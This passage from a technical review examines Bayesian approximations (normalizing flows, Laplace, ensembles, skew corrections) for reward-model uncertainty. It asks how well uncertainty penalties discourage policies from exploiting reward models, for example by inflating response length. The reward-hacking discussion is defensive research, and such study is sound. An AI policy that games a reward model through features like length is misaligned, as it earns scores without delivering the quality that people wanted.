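Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin (2023), in *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows*, tested a sparse posterior that combines a multiplicative flow with a separate probability that each weight is switched on. In a logistic regression with highly correlated variables, it picked out the relevant variables better than its mean-field counterpart did. The on-off switches are still independent of one another, so only the flow can represent that exactly one of two duplicate variables is in use. It does this by pushing one multiplier towards zero when the other is large.

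Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that flows fit awkward regression posteriors well when there are few parameters. In *Model Informed Flows for Bayesian Inference of Probabilistic Programs*, Ko and Domke (2025) built a flow that takes information from the model's prior as input and processes the variables in the model's hierarchical order. It gave tighter approximations on both hierarchical models, where some parameters control the spread of others, and non-hierarchical ones. They started from a proof that combining a full-covariance Gaussian with an existing method that learns how best to re-express the model's parameters gives exactly an autoregressive flow with two additions.

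Li, Huggins and colleagues (2025), in *Normalizing Flow Regression for Bayesian Inference with Offline Likelihood Evaluations*, fitted the flow's log-density to values of the log posterior by regression, instead of using the ELBO. The values came from earlier searches for the posterior's peak, and one extra parameter accounted for the unknown constant log p(D). Log-densities approach minus infinity where the posterior is nearly zero, so ordinary squared error would use the flow's capacity to fit regions that hardly matter. Where the log posterior is below a threshold, the method therefore requires only that the flow's value be low too. On problems from neuroscience and biology, it matched or outperformed existing methods.

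The computation required is less encouraging. *Asymptotically exact variational flows via involutive MCMC kernels* (2025) fits flows to a 4-parameter regression with Student-t noise and an 83-parameter sparse linear regression. Choosing among three learning rates and two flow lengths, with five runs of each combination, took 30 training runs of 50,000 steps per problem. Training the flows took orders of magnitude more computation than the paper's own method, which builds its approximation from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) steps. On a spatial model with 1,600 parameters, the flows had not finished training after 48 hours, and a last-layer posterior over 4,096 features has more than twice as many dimensions. *Rényi-Regularized Flow-Based Variational Inference for Bayesian Calibration* (2026) compares its flows with a reference posterior computed on a grid of two parameters. This is about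 the most convincing check available, but it is infeasible in thousands of dimensions.

Some researchers put flows over network weights in regression-like problems. *Learning stochastic multiscale models through normalizing flows* (2026) cites the heavy computation MCMC requires as its reason. But most of the evidence on networks comes from classifiers.

### The first flow posteriors over network weights

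Louizos and Welling tested multiplicative flows on small convolutional networks in 2017. On handwritten digits, the flow posterior had a test error of 0.7%, against 0.9% for a mean-field Gaussian with the same prior. On photographs in five classes, the flow's error was 16% and the Gaussian's was 22%. Dropout, a much simpler method that randomly switches off units, had an error of 0.5% on the digits and 16% on the photographs, so the flow improved on mean-field inference but not on the best simple alternative.

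The researchers were more interested in unfamiliar inputs. When they showed letters to networks trained on digits, the network with the flow posterior made the fewest confident predictions. On photographs from five classes held out of training, its uncertainty was about the same as the mean-field network's, but it was more accurate on the familiar classes.

One of Louizos and Welling's tests resembles over-optimisation, because it searches for inputs that make the network fail. They altered each image slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. On digits, the flow network's accuracy soon fell almost to chance, but its predictions also became nearly uniform, so an observer could have seen that something was wrong. On photographs, every method they tried stayed overconfident. They suspected that the photographs' higher dimension caused this. If they are right, reward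 models may have the same problem, because their inputs are much more varied than digits.

They also fitted 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with the noise variance fixed at its true value. The flow's uncertainty widened outside the range of the data, and its plot looked closer to the known posterior than the plots for the alternatives did. None of these experiments measured the distance to the exact posterior, so we can't tell from them how much approximation error the flow removed.

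### How much of the gap does refinement close?

Kristiadi and colleagues did measure it. As a reference they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle moving over the log posterior as if over a landscape and records its positions. If the simulation runs long enough, these positions are samples from the exact posterior. Each step needs a pass over all the data, which is feasible for a network's last layer.

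On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, they drew 10,000 samples from a last-layer Laplace approximation and only 10 from HMC, under the same prior and likelihood. The calibration error, here for the probability of the predicted class, was 10.5% for Laplace and 3.4% for HMC. More samples from the wrong distribution don't help. They then refined the Laplace approximation and made predictions from 20 samples. The calibration errors, in percent, were:

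| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.7 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 3.2 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Refined, 1 flow layer | 5.2 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Refined, 5 flow layers | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Refined, 30 flow layers | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| HMC (600 samples) | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Five flow layers closed nearly all of the calibration gap on all three datasets, while accuracy barely changed. On Fashion-MNIST, the posterior also moved closer to HMC's, with a standard measure of the distance between their samples falling from 0.418 to 0.022.

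The CIFAR-10 column is weaker evidence than it looks. A single flow layer brought the calibration error down to HMC's level, but the refined posterior was further from HMC's samples than the unrefined one (0.346 against 0.299). Using 10,000 samples and the same prior as HMC also cut the Laplace approximation's calibration error from 9.8% to 4.9%. Since that approximation is Gaussian, most of the apparent gain on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the number of samples or the choice of prior. On Fashion-MNIST, the same change reduces Laplace's error only from 11.1% to 10.5%, so the posterior's shape does seem to matter there.

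Corrections that need less computation can also match the flow. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by one number chosen on held-out data, reached 3.2% on Fashion-MNIST without any posterior. A closed-form formula for averaging predictions over the original Laplace posterior reached 3.3%. Kristiadi and colleagues rightly distrust that second result, which they attribute to two errors cancelling, because Laplace posteriors are often too uncertain on large networks and the formula understates uncertainty. But if the Laplace posterior was too uncertain, a more accurate posterior improves calibration by *lowering* the reported uncertainty, which would make an uncertainty penalty smaller.

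They also refined a posterior over all the weights of a small network with 50 hidden units. Thirty flow layers cut the calibration error from 7.7% to 4.6%, nearly equal to HMC's 4.5%. The average log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and also reflects accuracy, fell from 0.360 to 0.343, closing only about a quarter of the gap to HMC's 0.291, perhaps because a flow that starts from a Gaussian around one peak does not reach the others. On three text-classification tasks, refinement with five layers matched or slightly beat HMC's log-loss on two and closed about a third of the gap on the other. These results are probably the most relevant to reward models, but Kristiadi and colleagues report them without error bars.

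For unfamiliar inputs the picture is different. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of genuine test images would pass, and counted how many foreign images passed too. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST:

| Foreign images | Laplace | Refined, 5 layers | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 84.7% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Digits | 77.9% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| Japanese characters | 78.5% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

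Here the refined posterior was slightly worse than the crude one, and so was HMC. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, refinement improved results by about two percentage points. The refined posterior ended up close to HMC in every case, as it should, but on Fashion-MNIST even HMC failed to flag about four in five out-of-distribution images. Refinement removed approximation error but left model error, which includes error from the frozen features.

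### One network or twenty

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether refinement still helps when one can train a deep ensemble. They trained 30 networks for each of five tasks: CIFAR-10 with two architectures, CIFAR-100, sentiment classification of film reviews, and a regression predicting molecular energy. They combined these into ensembles of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks, and gave each member either no posterior, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a Laplace approximation refined by ten radial layers. They also included SWAG, which fits a Gaussian over all the weights to their values late in training, and SWA, which uses only the average of those values. The table gives average ranks from 1 (best) to 5. The log score is the average log probability of the correct outcome.

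| Posterior of each member | Calibration, 1 network | Log score, 1 network | Calibration, 20 networks | Log score, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Laplace | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Flow-refined Laplace | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

For a single network, the flow gave the best calibration but SWAG had a better log score, so a Gaussian posterior over the whole network can help more than a flexible posterior over its last layer. In ensembles of 20, the plain networks did better than those with flows. This reversal was clearest on CIFAR-100, where the flow cut a single network's calibration error from 6.6% to 1.3%, but ensembles of 20 had an error of 10.3% with flows and 4.9% without.

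Averaging probably explains much of this. Even if every member is well calibrated alone, averaging makes the probabilities less extreme where members disagree, while the ensemble is right more often than any member, so its confidence ends up too low. Jordahn and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, and it fits their finding that shrinking the Laplace and SWAG covariances in ensembles improved the log score in almost every case. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference. They also note that a last-layer posterior ignores most of the network, and that the priors may be poor.

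The reversal did not occur on every task. On the sentiment task, ensembles of 20 had a calibration error of 1.8% with flows and 2.4% without. On the molecule task, flows slightly improved the log score, prediction error and calibration at every ensemble size above two, although plain SWA ensembles had an even better log score. Flows also tended to overfit on that task, and Jordahn and colleagues had to stop training them early.

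In this comparison, the prior was tuned separately for Laplace and for the flow, which makes it fairer than the one in the main tables of Kristiadi and colleagues. As a result, the flow's advantage for single networks is smaller. On CIFAR-10, calibration error fell from 1.8% to 1.3% with the smaller architecture and from 1.6% to 1.5% with the larger one. Using more networks improves accuracy more. On the smaller architecture, five plain networks had 95.1% accuracy and a log score of −0.151, against 93.8% and −0.199 for one refined network.

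Jordahn and colleagues tested how well ensembles detect unfamiliar data by measuring how often an unfamiliar input received more uncertainty than a familiar one. Ensembles with posteriors did slightly better than plain ensembles, even at sizes 10 and 20, but at those sizes their predictions on familiar data were worse. For flows on CIFAR-100, the log score at size 20 was −0.805, against −0.755 for the plain ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues call the benefit marginal, and the best posterior for detection varied from task to task.

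There is therefore good support only for the narrow claim that refining the last layer improves the calibration of a single network on data like its training data. Gains on unfamiliar data are small and inconsistent, and refinement within a large ensemble often makes results worse. Among these experiments, only the adversarial test of Louizos and Welling involves a search for inputs that exploit the network's errors.

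### Can depth replace a flexible posterior?

Researchers have assumed since the early 1990s that an approximate posterior with independent weights is too crude for neural networks. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues that this is true of shallow networks but largely false of deep ones. Predictions depend on the function a network computes, and a deep network can turn simple distributions over weights into complicated distributions over functions.

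For example, suppose a network without activation functions has two outputs, m₁ = u·v₁ and m₂ = u·v₂, for an input of 1. If the three weights are independent with mean 1, and u has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the others 0.1, the outputs have a correlation of 0.95 because they share u. With a single layer of independent weights, they would be uncorrelated. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with three layers of independent weights, every pair of entries in the combined matrix can be correlated, and that a popular structured Gaussian is a special case of the resulting distributions. They extended part of this result to networks with piecewise-linear activations, as long as the activations are never exactly zero.

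Their strongest theorem shows that a regression network with two hidden layers and independent weight distributions can approximate any posterior predictive density to any desired accuracy, provided that density is continuous and positive everywhere. The first hidden layer needs at least one more unit than there are inputs, and the second may need to be arbitrarily wide. The proof uses some of the weights as a source of noise and makes the rest nearly deterministic, so that they compute the function that turns this noise into the target distribution. This is close to what a flow does, except that the network itself serves as the learned map.

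The theorem shows that a good mean-field posterior exists, but not that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give reasons to doubt that it will: the construction may need enormous width and tiny weight variances, both of which can lead to a very low ELBO, and a suitable prior over the weights may be hard to choose. For reward models, the theorem is also limited because it covers the distribution of only one output at one input at a time, whereas comparing two responses depends on the joint distribution of their rewards, including the correlation between them.

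"Liberty or Depth" examines real posteriors by running HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights and fitting two Gaussians to the samples around one peak, one with full covariance and one with independent weights. The error from assuming independence was large in shallow networks and fell quickly with depth. In published results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the paper finds similar accuracy with and without covariances. It describes the differences in calibration for SWAG as marginal, but the calibration errors were 4.6% and 5.7% with independent weights and about half that, 2.0% and 2.8%, with covariances.

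The main opposing result is a 2020 proof by Foong and colleagues that mean-field regression networks with one hidden layer can fail badly, for example by giving too little uncertainty between two clusters of data. They conjectured that deeper networks have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the proof covers only one hidden layer and is consistent with their own theorems. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) later showed a three-layer network with significant uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC gave. Farquhar also made an exception for tasks such as transfer and continual learning, which reuse the distribution over weights.

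Some recent work uses approximations that need less computation. The benchmark of *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses a mean-field Gaussian for its Bayesian networks. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) gives the weights heavy-tailed Student-t distributions but treats them as independent, citing an earlier finding that posterior covariances become effectively diagonal.

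None of this settles whether a flow is worth using, because Farquhar and colleagues measured the harm from assuming independence and explicitly not the harm from assuming a Gaussian. Their argument also doesn't apply to a last-layer posterior, which has no further random layers to create correlations. But a full covariance matrix over 4,096 weights is practical to compute, and it represents those correlations directly. A flow on the last layer of a reward model is therefore worth the extra computation only if it gains enough from modelling any skew or other non-Gaussian shape that the Bradley-Terry likelihood leaves in the posterior.

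## The shape of the posterior over a reward model, and what a flow can change in it

The Bradley-Terry likelihood skews the posterior over a reward model's last layer, but only in some directions. In others, the posterior is identical to the prior, and no approximation can improve on that. Both results follow from a short derivation when the last layer is linear.

### The posterior for a linear reward head

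Write z = h(x, y) for the features that the frozen network computes, so that the reward is θ·z. For comparison i, let uᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice is then pᵢ = σ(θ·uᵢ). Suppose the prior on θ is isotropic, meaning that every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same standard deviation τ. The log posterior is

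log p(θ | D) = Σ log σ(θ·uᵢ) − |θ|²/(2τ²) + constant

The comparisons depend on the rewards only through the differences uᵢ, so a constant added to every reward cancels, as does any added term that depends only on the prompt.

Both terms are concave in θ, and the second is strictly concave, so the posterior has exactly one peak. A flow's ability to represent several peaks is therefore of no use here, and the flow can only correct the skew and the tails.

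The Laplace approximation needs the curvature at the peak θ̂. Differentiating twice gives

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ + I/τ²

and the approximate posterior is N(θ̂, H⁻¹). A response with features z then has a mean reward of θ̂·z and a variance of zᵀH⁻¹z. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the model gives even odds and only 0.016 when it gives the rater's choice 98.4%, so comparisons that the model already predicts confidently add little curvature. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply this approximation to a head of about 512 weights on a frozen language model, and use the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for next.

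The raw variance zᵀH⁻¹z can mislead an uncertainty penalty. Suppose one feature equals 1 for every response and its weight has a prior standard deviation of 5. The feature cancels in every comparison, so its weight keeps its prior variance, and every response's reported variance includes an extra 25. Take two responses, one whose other features contribute a variance of 5 and one whose other features contribute none. Their reported standard deviations are 5.5 and 5.0. A penalty of one standard deviation separates them by 0.5 points, when it should separate them by 2.2. (A penalty on the variance avoids this, because the 25 cancels.)

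The remedy is to measure uncertainty about differences in reward. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for training methods that sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce those scoring above the group's average. If z̄ is the group's average feature vector, response j's margin over the average is θ·(zⱼ − z̄), with standard deviation

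sⱼ = √((zⱼ − z̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (zⱼ − z̄))

Any constant shift has cancelled. Under the Laplace posterior, the margin has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−|margin|/sⱼ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When the sign is wrong, training reinforces a response it should suppress. Their method replaces H with a simple ball of plausible weights, because H requires the training comparisons, which users of a published reward model may not have.

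### Directions that no comparison varied

Suppose some direction v in feature space never varied within a pair, so that v·uᵢ = 0 for every comparison. Split the weights into two parts, θ = a + b, where a lies in the space spanned by the difference vectors and b is perpendicular to it. Since b·uᵢ = 0, the likelihood depends on a alone. An isotropic Gaussian prior splits as well, because |θ|² = |a|² + |b|². The posterior is therefore

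p(a, b | D) ∝ [p(D | a) p(a)] · p(b)

The second factor is the prior on b. In every direction that the comparisons never varied, the exact posterior is therefore the prior, and it is independent of what was learned about the other directions. The prior there is Gaussian with curvature exactly 1/τ², so the Laplace approximation is already exact and a flow can at best match it.

With a prior that correlates a and b, the data can shift b indirectly, but only by way of that assumed correlation.

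Such directions are common when comparisons are scarce. N comparisons span at most N directions, so 2,000 comparisons and 4,096 features leave at least 2,096 directions in which the reported uncertainty is the τ the developer chose. If an exploit moves a response 1 unit along one of them, the reported standard deviation is 5 when τ = 5 and 0.5 when τ = 0.5, even though the data are the same. An uncertainty penalty can still work well here because it discourages the exploit in proportion to its distance from anything compared, but the strength of the penalty depends on the assumed τ.

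It also depends on the code. The formulas printed in *RewardUQ* average the loss over the comparisons when fitting θ̂ but sum it when computing H, with the same prior term in both. Taken literally, with 62,000 comparisons, they imply a prior about 250 times narrower for the fit than for the uncertainty.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proved a version of this result for the first layer of a neural network. Their simplest case is a border pixel that is black in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect predictions on the training data, so their posterior is the same as their prior, while ordinary training with weight decay drives them to zero.

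This contrast matters for deep ensembles, because ordinary training produces their members. Linear heads trained to convergence on the same frozen features and the same data, with the same weight decay, all reach the single peak θ̂, so they never disagree. RewardUQ's ensembles instead penalise each member for moving away from its own random starting point. In a linear head, this penalty preserves the starting spread in every unvaried direction. If the starting points are drawn from the prior, the ensemble therefore reproduces the exact posterior's uncertainty in those directions.

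### Ten comparisons that all went the same way

A flow can help only in directions along which the data vary. Suppose a reward model has two features, and the prior standard deviation is 5 for both weights. Ten comparisons pair responses that differ by 1 unit in the first feature, say length, and the longer response wins every time. The second feature never varies.

The weight on the second feature has a posterior standard deviation of 5 under every method that gets the problem right. For the length weight, the posterior density is proportional to

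σ(θ)¹⁰ · exp(−θ²/50)

This density peaks at 4.1, where the gain in likelihood from a larger weight balances the decrease in prior density. Numerical integration is easy in one dimension, and summing the density at the whole numbers from 0 to 22 is enough to give the mean and standard deviation to two digits. The table compares the exact posterior with four approximations.

| Posterior for the length weight | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% bound | 95% bound |
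|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 4.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Laplace with unweighted H | 4.1 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Laplace with skew correction | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| Gaussian with the highest ELBO | 5.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| Exact | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 10.9 |

The exact posterior is skewed to the right. Any weight above about 6 predicts the ten wins almost perfectly, so the density there follows the tail of the prior. The Laplace approximation gives a 3.3% probability that raters prefer shorter responses, compared with about 0.005% under the exact posterior.

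*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) describes the same failure on another right-skewed distribution, where the Laplace approximation misses the mass to the right and underestimates the mean because it uses only information at the peak.

Suppose a developer uses the 5% bound as a cautious score. Each extra unit of length adds 0.4 points under Laplace and 2.1 points under the exact posterior. Optimising a language model against the exact bound would therefore sacrifice five times as much of some other good quality to gain a unit of length as optimising against the Laplace bound. If the score instead subtracts a penalty of two standard deviations, an extra unit of length lowers it by 0.4 points under Laplace but raises it by 0.2 points under the exact posterior. Correcting the approximation error therefore weakens both scores as a defence if length is the exploit.

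The Laplace approximation happens to protect against this exploit because of its error, but that doesn't make it the better posterior. If people do like longer responses, using it means missing a real improvement. The same error makes the bound too high for a response with the disfavoured feature. For a response one unit *shorter*, the exact 5% bound is −10.9 and the Laplace bound is only −7.8. Correcting the skew lowers the penalty on features that won the comparisons, which are the ones exploits usually exaggerate, and raises it on features that lost.

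A flow can also change the ranking of responses even with no penalty in the reward. Under a Gaussian posterior centred on the peak, the average reward equals the ordinary reward model's score. The skewed posterior has a different mean, so here the average reward for a unit of length rises from 4.1 to 5.7.

### Cheaper ways to correct the skew

The fourth row of the table weakens the case for flows. A plain Gaussian, fitted by maximising the ELBO instead of placed at the peak, gives the exact 5% bound to within rounding. It can move its centre to the right, and that is most of what the lower bound needs. It remains too narrow and misses the long right tail, which a flow could represent, but a penalty on high-scoring long responses doesn't use that tail directly. A flow that outperforms a Laplace approximation on a reward model may therefore owe its gain to being fitted by the ELBO, and the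 fair comparison is with a Gaussian fitted the same way. (The match is partly luck. With a two-standard-deviation penalty, the fitted Gaussian's narrowness would leave 1.4 points per unit of length, against 0.2 under the exact posterior.)

A formula can also supply the skew. Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023), in *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*, keep the third derivative of the log posterior, which the Laplace approximation discards. For the reward head, let δ be the deviation of a Gaussian draw from the peak. The cubic term is

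c(δ) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(2pᵢ − 1)(uᵢ·δ)³

We can sample from the corrected posterior without any training by drawing δ from the Laplace Gaussian, keeping it with probability Φ(0.209·c(δ)), and otherwise replacing it with −δ. In the example, this raises the 5% bound from 0.4 to 1.9, where the exact value is 2.1, but moves the mean only about half as far as it should. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) derives a related correction for logistic regression that improved posterior means and quantiles in the paper's two-dimensional experiments.

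Kristiadi and colleagues did show a flow recovering this kind of skew in a logistic regression with two weights and 50 data points. The exact posterior was visibly skewed, and both the Laplace approximation and a variational Gaussian put probability where the exact posterior had almost none. The flow-refined posterior was skewed like the HMC samples and closer to them than either Gaussian was.

Their radial layers may do less for a reward head with thousands of weights. If 2,096 directions keep a prior standard deviation of 5, a typical draw lies at least about 229 from the layer's centre, and that distance varies by only 1 or 2% between draws. The layer's stretch depends only on this distance, so it is nearly the same for every draw. The layer therefore adds almost no skew in any single direction, and it disturbs those 2,096 directions, where the Laplace approximation was already exact.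 A planar layer seems the better choice here because it can bend the distribution along one direction and leave the rest unchanged.

A common shortcut has a much larger effect than any of these refinements. RewardUQ leaves the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) out of H, following earlier work that had to update H with little computation as new comparisons arrived. In the example, this lowers the standard deviation from 2.2 to 0.32. Restoring the factor corrects this without a flow, but rescaling the penalty cannot fully do so because the size of the error depends on the comparisons. The shortcut understates the standard deviation by a factor of 2 with ten comparisons at even odds and by a factor of 7 with ten one-sided comparisons, so it is most overconfident about the features that always won.

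### When the skew is large enough to matter

With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, the same ten comparisons give a nearly Gaussian posterior. The Laplace approximation has a mean of 1.63, a standard deviation of 0.65 and a 5% bound of 0.56, and the exact values are 1.71, 0.66 and 0.67. Narrowing the prior lowered the exact bound from 2.1 to 0.7. Correcting the posterior's shape moved the bound by roughly as much under the wide prior, but by far less under the narrow one.

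A rough formula shows what drives the skew. For n comparisons that differ by 1 unit in a single feature, with p the fitted probability that the higher value wins,

skewness ≈ (2p − 1) · n p(1 − p) / (n p(1 − p) + 1/τ²)^(3/2)

The formula gives 0.25 for the narrow prior and 1.7 for the wide one, where integration gives 0.23 and 0.93, so it overestimates large skews but still shows that they are large. When p is one half, the skew is zero regardless of the number of comparisons. When the data dominate the prior, the formula reduces to (2p − 1)/√(n p(1 − p)). If the longer response wins three times in four, the skewness is about 0.26 after 20 comparisons and 0.04 after 1,000.

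Durante and colleagues proved the same rate in general. With a fixed number of parameters, the error of the Gaussian (Laplace) approximation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and that of their corrected version as 1/n. In a simulation with exponentially distributed data, the Gaussian needed about ten times as many observations to match the corrected version's accuracy. They also found a non-negligible error in the Gaussian's posterior means on two clinical datasets, one with 27 observations and 3 parameters and the other with 333 observations and about 130 parameters.

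The second dataset is closer to the reward-model case, where the number of weights may be a sizeable fraction of the number of comparisons. The guarantee for the corrected approximation requires far fewer parameters than the cube root of the number of observations, which is about 40 for 62,000 comparisons. A reward head may have 4,096 weights. The theory therefore doesn't establish that either approximation is accurate for a reward head, although a strong prior reduces the effective number of parameters.

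One-sidedness is also more common in high dimensions than the example suggests. Statisticians call it separation when some combination of features predicts every outcome perfectly. If the N difference vectors are linearly independent, which is typical when there are fewer comparisons than features, some θ satisfies θ·uᵢ = 1 for all of them, so the data are separated. Scaling up such a θ always improves the fit, so only the prior stops the weights from growing. For the same reason, separated data have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, as Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) explain in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*.

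The prior's tail therefore becomes the posterior's tail. Ghosh and colleagues studied Cauchy priors, whose tails are so heavy that the distribution has no mean. They proved that a weight's posterior mean fails to exist exactly when its feature alone separates the outcomes, as length does in the example. Under a Cauchy prior, the average reward of a long response would be undefined, and sample averages from a flow that matched the posterior would never converge. Ghosh and colleagues found Gaussian priors preferable under separation.

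Choosing the width of a Gaussian prior from the data brings back the skew. A common method, which Kristiadi and colleagues used for their Laplace approximations, picks the prior that maximises the marginal likelihood p(D). In the example, p(D) is 0.03 for a prior standard deviation of 1 and 0.29 for 5, and it keeps rising towards one half as the prior widens. With one-sided comparisons, the method therefore favours wide priors, for which the Laplace approximation is least accurate. In a full reward head, features with mixed results would limit the shared width.

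A flow on the last layer is most likely to matter when the comparisons are few and one-sided and the prior is wide. Even then, a fitted Gaussian or a skew formula may achieve much of the gain. For features with hundreds of mixed results, the Laplace approximation is close enough.

### When the network learns the features too

A last-layer posterior cannot reflect the possibility that the frozen features map an exploit onto a familiar response. Ono and colleagues show what a head-only analysis misses. They compute how fast a response's margin changes as the weights change. For the whole network, the squared rate is

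|zⱼ − z̄|² + (a term for the change in the features)

The second term is never negative, so a small change spread over all the weights can reverse a margin at least as easily as a change of the same size to the head alone.

Yang and colleagues extend the posterior to low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices A and B whose product BA is added to a frozen weight matrix. They approximate the reward as linear in the adapter weights near the fitted values. The variance is then gᵀΣg, where Σ is the Laplace covariance and g, the vector of derivatives of the reward with respect to those weights, replaces z. Under this approximation, the result about unvaried directions still holds, with differences in g replacing differences in z.

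The exact posterior over the adapters is not Gaussian, and more data will not make it so, because the reward depends on the adapters only through the product BA. The posterior therefore runs along a curve, as it does for the product w₂·w₁ in a small network. A flow has more non-Gaussian shape to represent here than in the last layer, but part of that shape doesn't affect any reward.

With learned features, a direction that no comparison varied can raise the mean reward, whereas in a linear head it affects only the spread, because its weight averages zero. Suppose the second feature of the example feeds a hidden unit that adds max(0, w·z₂) to the reward. No comparison varied z₂, so w keeps its prior, with mean zero and standard deviation 5. For a new response with z₂ = 1, the unit therefore adds 5/√(2π), or about 2 points, to the exact posterior mean, even though there are no data about the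 feature. An ordinary network with w = 0 adds nothing. The unit's output has a standard deviation of 2.9, so a penalty of one standard deviation would cancel the bonus, but ranking by the posterior mean alone would encourage exploiting the feature.

Izmailov and colleagues measured this effect on image classifiers. On heavily pixelated photographs, a network averaged over HMC samples was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, even though the averaged network was more than five points better on clean photographs. They found that cruder approximations tied closely to ordinary training avoid the problem. A flow over all the weights that came close to the exact posterior would presumably have the same problem as HMC.

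The proposed remedy is a prior with very little variance in the directions in which the training inputs never varied, and it made the predictions considerably more robust. For a reward model, the same prior would remove the false bonus but also shrink the reported uncertainty in those directions, so an uncertainty penalty would deduct almost nothing when a response moves along them.

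## How a flexible fit can go wrong unnoticed, and which checks catch it

Even if a flow can represent the exact posterior, training may not find it. Training can settle on one part of the posterior, and the ELBO and the predictions on familiar data may still look good.

### Two reward hypotheses, one of them lost

Suppose the comparisons are consistent with two explanations of what raters like. In one, a feature is worth about 0 points per unit, and in the other, about 4. The exact posterior for the feature's weight is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The whole mixture has a standard deviation of 2.06.

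A linear head with a Gaussian prior cannot have this posterior, because its posterior has only one peak. Two peaks can arise when the network also learns its features, when a sparse prior favours keeping only one of two near-duplicate features, or when the likelihood allows for two kinds of rater.

The table shows how different approximations affect the score of a response with one unit of the feature, if the developer subtracts one standard deviation from the average reward.

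| Approximation | Reverse KL | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 2 | 2.06 | −0.06 |
| Only the peak at 4 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Only the peak at 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Best Gaussian centred midway | 1.87 | 2 | 1.74 | 0.26 |

The second row is the dangerous case, because a policy that adds three units of the feature gets a penalised score of 10.5 under the collapsed posterior and −0.2 under the exact one. The collapsed posterior has lost the disagreement between the two hypotheses, which was the only warning that the feature might be worthless.

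Reverse KL only weakly penalises a missing peak. An approximation q that keeps only the peak at 4 has twice the posterior's density there, because the other half of the posterior's probability is elsewhere. So log q − log p is ln 2 = 0.69 at practically every draw from q, and its average, the reverse KL, is also 0.69. This value does not depend on the distance between the peaks. In general, if q keeps only a well-separated region that holds a share w of the posterior, the reverse KL is −ln w, so dropping a 20% minority gives only 0.22. The forward divergence KL(p||q) averages over the posterior instead. It is 15.3 here and grows with the square of the distance between the peaks, but estimating it requires draws from the posterior, which we don't have.

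An ELBO shortfall of 0.69 is also impossible to spot in practice. It equals the log-loss on a single comparison where the model gives even odds, while the total log-loss for 62,000 comparisons may run to tens of thousands. And since log p(D) is unknown, nobody can tell that the ELBO should have been 0.69 higher.

### Why training misses a peak the flow could represent

A Gaussian fits better when it drops a peak, because covering both would give a divergence of 1.87. A flow could in principle cover both and bring the divergence to zero. Even moving 1% of the flow's probability to the lost peak would lower the divergence from 0.69 to 0.64.

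But gradient steps move draws continuously, and the low density between the peaks keeps them from crossing. Midway between the peaks, the posterior density is 0.07% of its value at either peak, so the local slope pushes back any draw that moves towards the middle. Draws also rarely get that far. Only about one in 32,000 draws from the collapsed approximation falls below 2, so 10,000 updates with one draw each have a 27% chance of producing at least one.

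Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, studied this failure, known as mode collapse, on about the simplest target that shows it, a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance R. (The two-hypothesis example has R = 4 in these units.) In two dimensions, with a third of the probability in one mode, a RealNVP flow found both modes at R = 2.5 and lost one at R = 3.1.

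They then replaced the flow with a mixture of two Gaussians, which can represent the target exactly, but it also collapsed. With the weights fixed at their true values, both components could move to the same mode. With trainable weights, one component's weight could shrink to zero. Collapse was a stable outcome of training only above a critical separation. Below it, a vanishing component eventually recovered, but they estimate that the recovery time grows like exp(R²).

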